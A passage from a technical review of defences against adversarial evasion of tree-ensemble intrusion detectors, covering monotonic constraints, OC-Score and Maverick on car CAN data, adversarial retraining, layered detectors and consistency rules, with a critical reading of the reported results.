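A monotonic constraint doesn't suit a quantity such as pressure, which can be dangerous when it is too high or too low. Similarly, a detector that must treat a higher message rate as at least as suspicious as a lower one can't learn to flag a silent device without also flagging normal traffic. An engineer could replace a reading with its distance from the expected value, since a larger distance is normally worse. But an attacker who forges the reading can move it closer to the expected value, and the constraint doesn't prevent that.

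The protection can also fail when features are shares or averages. Suppose 10 of 100 messages are malformed, and the detector is monotonic in both the number and the share of malformed messages. If the attacker sends 100 more ordinary messages, the number stays at 10 but the share falls from 10% to 5%, so the score may fall. The guarantee covers only actions that move no feature in a direction that can lower the score.

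The loss of accuracy depends on how often the real relationship is the opposite of the one the constraint imposes. A defender can measure the loss by training the same model with and without the constraint and comparing detection rates at the same false-positive rate.

### Checking which leaves an input reaches

Another defence leaves the detector unchanged and looks for signs that someone has altered an input. Altered inputs tend to reach combinations of leaves that are rare in ordinary data. Devos and colleagues used this in a 2023 method called OC-Score, which compares the leaves an input reaches with those reached by each correctly classified training sample. The score is the number of trees in which the input and its closest match reach different leaves.

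Suppose the three-tree detector's training data contain attacks like (60, 0.5) and quiet traffic like (40, 0.1). An attacker alters an attack to (49, 0.39), which scores −0.9 and raises no alarm. It reaches the same leaves as the quiet traffic in Trees 1 and 2, but the same leaf as the attacks in Tree 3. Its list of leaves differs from the quiet traffic's in one tree and from the attacks' in two, so its OC-Score is 1, compared with 0 for an exact match.

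OC-Score is slow because it searches the whole collection of lists for every input. *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) presents Maverick, which replaces this search with an autoencoder. The autoencoder learns to reproduce the lists from correctly classified training samples. If it reproduces a new input's list badly, Maverick treats that input as a likely evasion.

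Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani prove less than the mathematical equivalence they claim between the two methods. Their proof assumes that altered inputs lie farther from the training lists than ordinary inputs do, then shows that a different distance measure preserves that order. It doesn't show that a trained autoencoder will learn the right distance measure, so the claim of equal accuracy depends on the experiments.

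The experiments used recordings from two cars, a 2019 Ford and a 2021 Genesis G80 with the faster CAN-FD network. The Ford's detector was a random forest, and the attacks were forged messages and denial of service. The Genesis's detector was an XGBoost model, and the attacks were floods, random messages and messages that caused malfunctions. Both detectors had 254 trees. The researchers used the verifier VoTE to alter messages to evade a surrogate model trained on a separate part of the data, then tested the detectors on equal numbers of altered and ordinary messages.

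| Car and detector | OC-Score, average time (µs) | Maverick, average time (µs) | OC-Score accuracy (%) | Maverick accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ford, random forest | 6,299 | 74 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Genesis, XGBoost | 31,539 | 56 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The researchers calculate that a message can arrive every 112 microseconds on either car's network at full speed. Maverick can keep up with this rate, but OC-Score is far too slow. The measurements come from a laptop processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, and a car's control units may be much slower. Training the autoencoder took 21 to 199 minutes, and an operator has to repeat it whenever the detector changes.

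On the Genesis data, Maverick wrongly flagged about 0.1% of ordinary messages on average and 0.3% in the worst of five runs. At 8,929 messages a second, that is roughly 9 and 27 false alarms every second. The underlying detectors made practically no errors on unaltered messages, which suggests that these recordings were easy to classify.

The experiments did not include an attacker who knew about the check. The simulated attacker knew the detector's type and features and had a surrogate model, but altered messages only to change the detector's verdict. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani discuss tampering with the training lists or the autoencoder, which is a different threat. A stronger test would count an evasion only if the altered message passed both the detector and Maverick.

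Such an attacker may well do better. An attack at a rate of 40 and a pressure change of 0.1 reaches the same leaves as quiet traffic, so Maverick, which looks for strange combinations of leaves, can't tell the two apart. Whether an attack can imitate normal traffic that closely and still do harm depends on the attack.

Maverick also estimates what kind of attack a flagged message was before the attacker altered it, with 93% accuracy on the Ford and 100% on the Genesis. This could help an analyst even if the alarm came from another system.

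### Retraining and layering network detectors

Some recent studies of network detectors retrain an existing model or add more models instead of changing how trees choose their splits. In *GAOR*, Thompson and Suomalainen (2025) generated altered training samples with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidates and keeps the best. They retrained a random forest and XGBoost with these samples and tested both on inputs altered to fool two surrogate models.

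XGBoost's accuracy fell from 100% to 40% on one set of altered inputs and rose from 80% to 100% on the other. The random forest got worse on both. Thompson and Suomalainen conclude that making models more robust lowers their accuracy, but the test is too weak to show by how much. Every result is a multiple of 20%, as it would be with only five test samples. A baseline described as having no model also scored 100% on the first set. The inputs came from a gradient-estimation method, which can miss evasions against boosted trees, and they were not adapted to the retrained models. Rajhans and Khawarey's larger retraining experiment also had uneven results.

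Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, combined seven models, including gradient boosting, a random forest and a neural network. A logistic regression turns their outputs into one verdict. If that verdict is benign, an autoencoder trained on benign traffic checks the record and can still raise an alarm. They also trained the combined classifier on altered attacks.

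They altered attacks by following a neural network's gradients and by training a second network to generate attack records that would pass as benign. These are the F1 scores on the UNSW-NB15 flows. The nearest-neighbour model in the last column classifies a record by the labels of the most similar training records.

| Test data | Gradient boosting (%) | Layered system (%) | Nearest neighbours (%) |
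|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 73.6 | 81.5 |
| Altered by a generating network | 74.4 | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| Altered with gradients | 75.0 | 78.1 | 83.0 |

The layered system beat gradient boosting on altered data but lost to it on ordinary data, and the nearest-neighbour model beat both throughout. On NSL-KDD, an older network dataset, the layered system had the best F1 in all three conditions. Whether combining so many models is justified therefore depends on the dataset.

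Most of the benefit came from training on altered attacks. On UNSW-NB15, this training raised the combined classifier's detection rate from 86.05% to 99.78%, and adding the autoencoder as well raised it only to 99.97%. On NSL-KDD, the autoencoder added 5.4 percentage points without the extra training and 2.7 with it.

Soltani and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.97%, but also an accuracy of 77.7% on the unaltered UNSW-NB15 data. If both figures describe the same model, nearly all its errors were false alarms, raised on more than 22% of benign records. The autoencoder's threshold may be part of the reason. It was set at the 95th percentile of reconstruction errors on validation data, so if those data were all benign, the autoencoder would flag about 5% of benign traffic.

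The gradient method altered attacks to evade a separate neural network, and the generating network trained against a small group of other models, so neither targeted the complete system. An attacker who knew about both layers would look for records that the classifier labels benign and the autoencoder reproduces well. Having two layers might still make evasion harder, because a change that gets an attack past the classifier may make the autoencoder reproduce it poorly, but we can't tell from these results how much harder.

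### Rules that link the readings

An operator can also pair boosted trees with simple rules that check whether measurements are consistent with each other. If a charging station reports a steady 7 kilowatts for two hours, it should also report delivering about 14 kilowatt-hours of energy. A report of 9 kilowatt-hours would break the rule, whatever score the trees gave it. The operator doesn't need labelled attacks to write such a rule, and it can catch a falsified reading that looks normal by itself.

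This works only if the readings come from separate sources. Arithmetic rules like the ones Zaro checked would rarely catch a real evasion attempt on a network, because the detector's own software calculates bytes per second from the packets it sees, and any traffic an attacker sends will satisfy the formula. A meter and a charging controller, by contrast, can disagree because each sends its own report.

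An attacker who knows the rules may be able to satisfy them with false readings that are consistent with each other, as in Hoque and colleagues' simulated grid. An attacker at the charging station who controlled both reports could likewise report 4.5 kilowatts to match the false 9 kilowatt-hours. Checking against a reading the attacker can't alter, such as one from the grid operator's own meter, would make this much harder.

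The rule needs some tolerance because meters have errors, clocks drift and charging power varies. With none, it would raise constant false alarms, but too much would let an attacker make small falsifications that may add up over time. An operator can set the tolerance from a long benign recording, then test the trees and the rule together against attacks that must satisfy the rule, evade the trees and still cause the intended harm.
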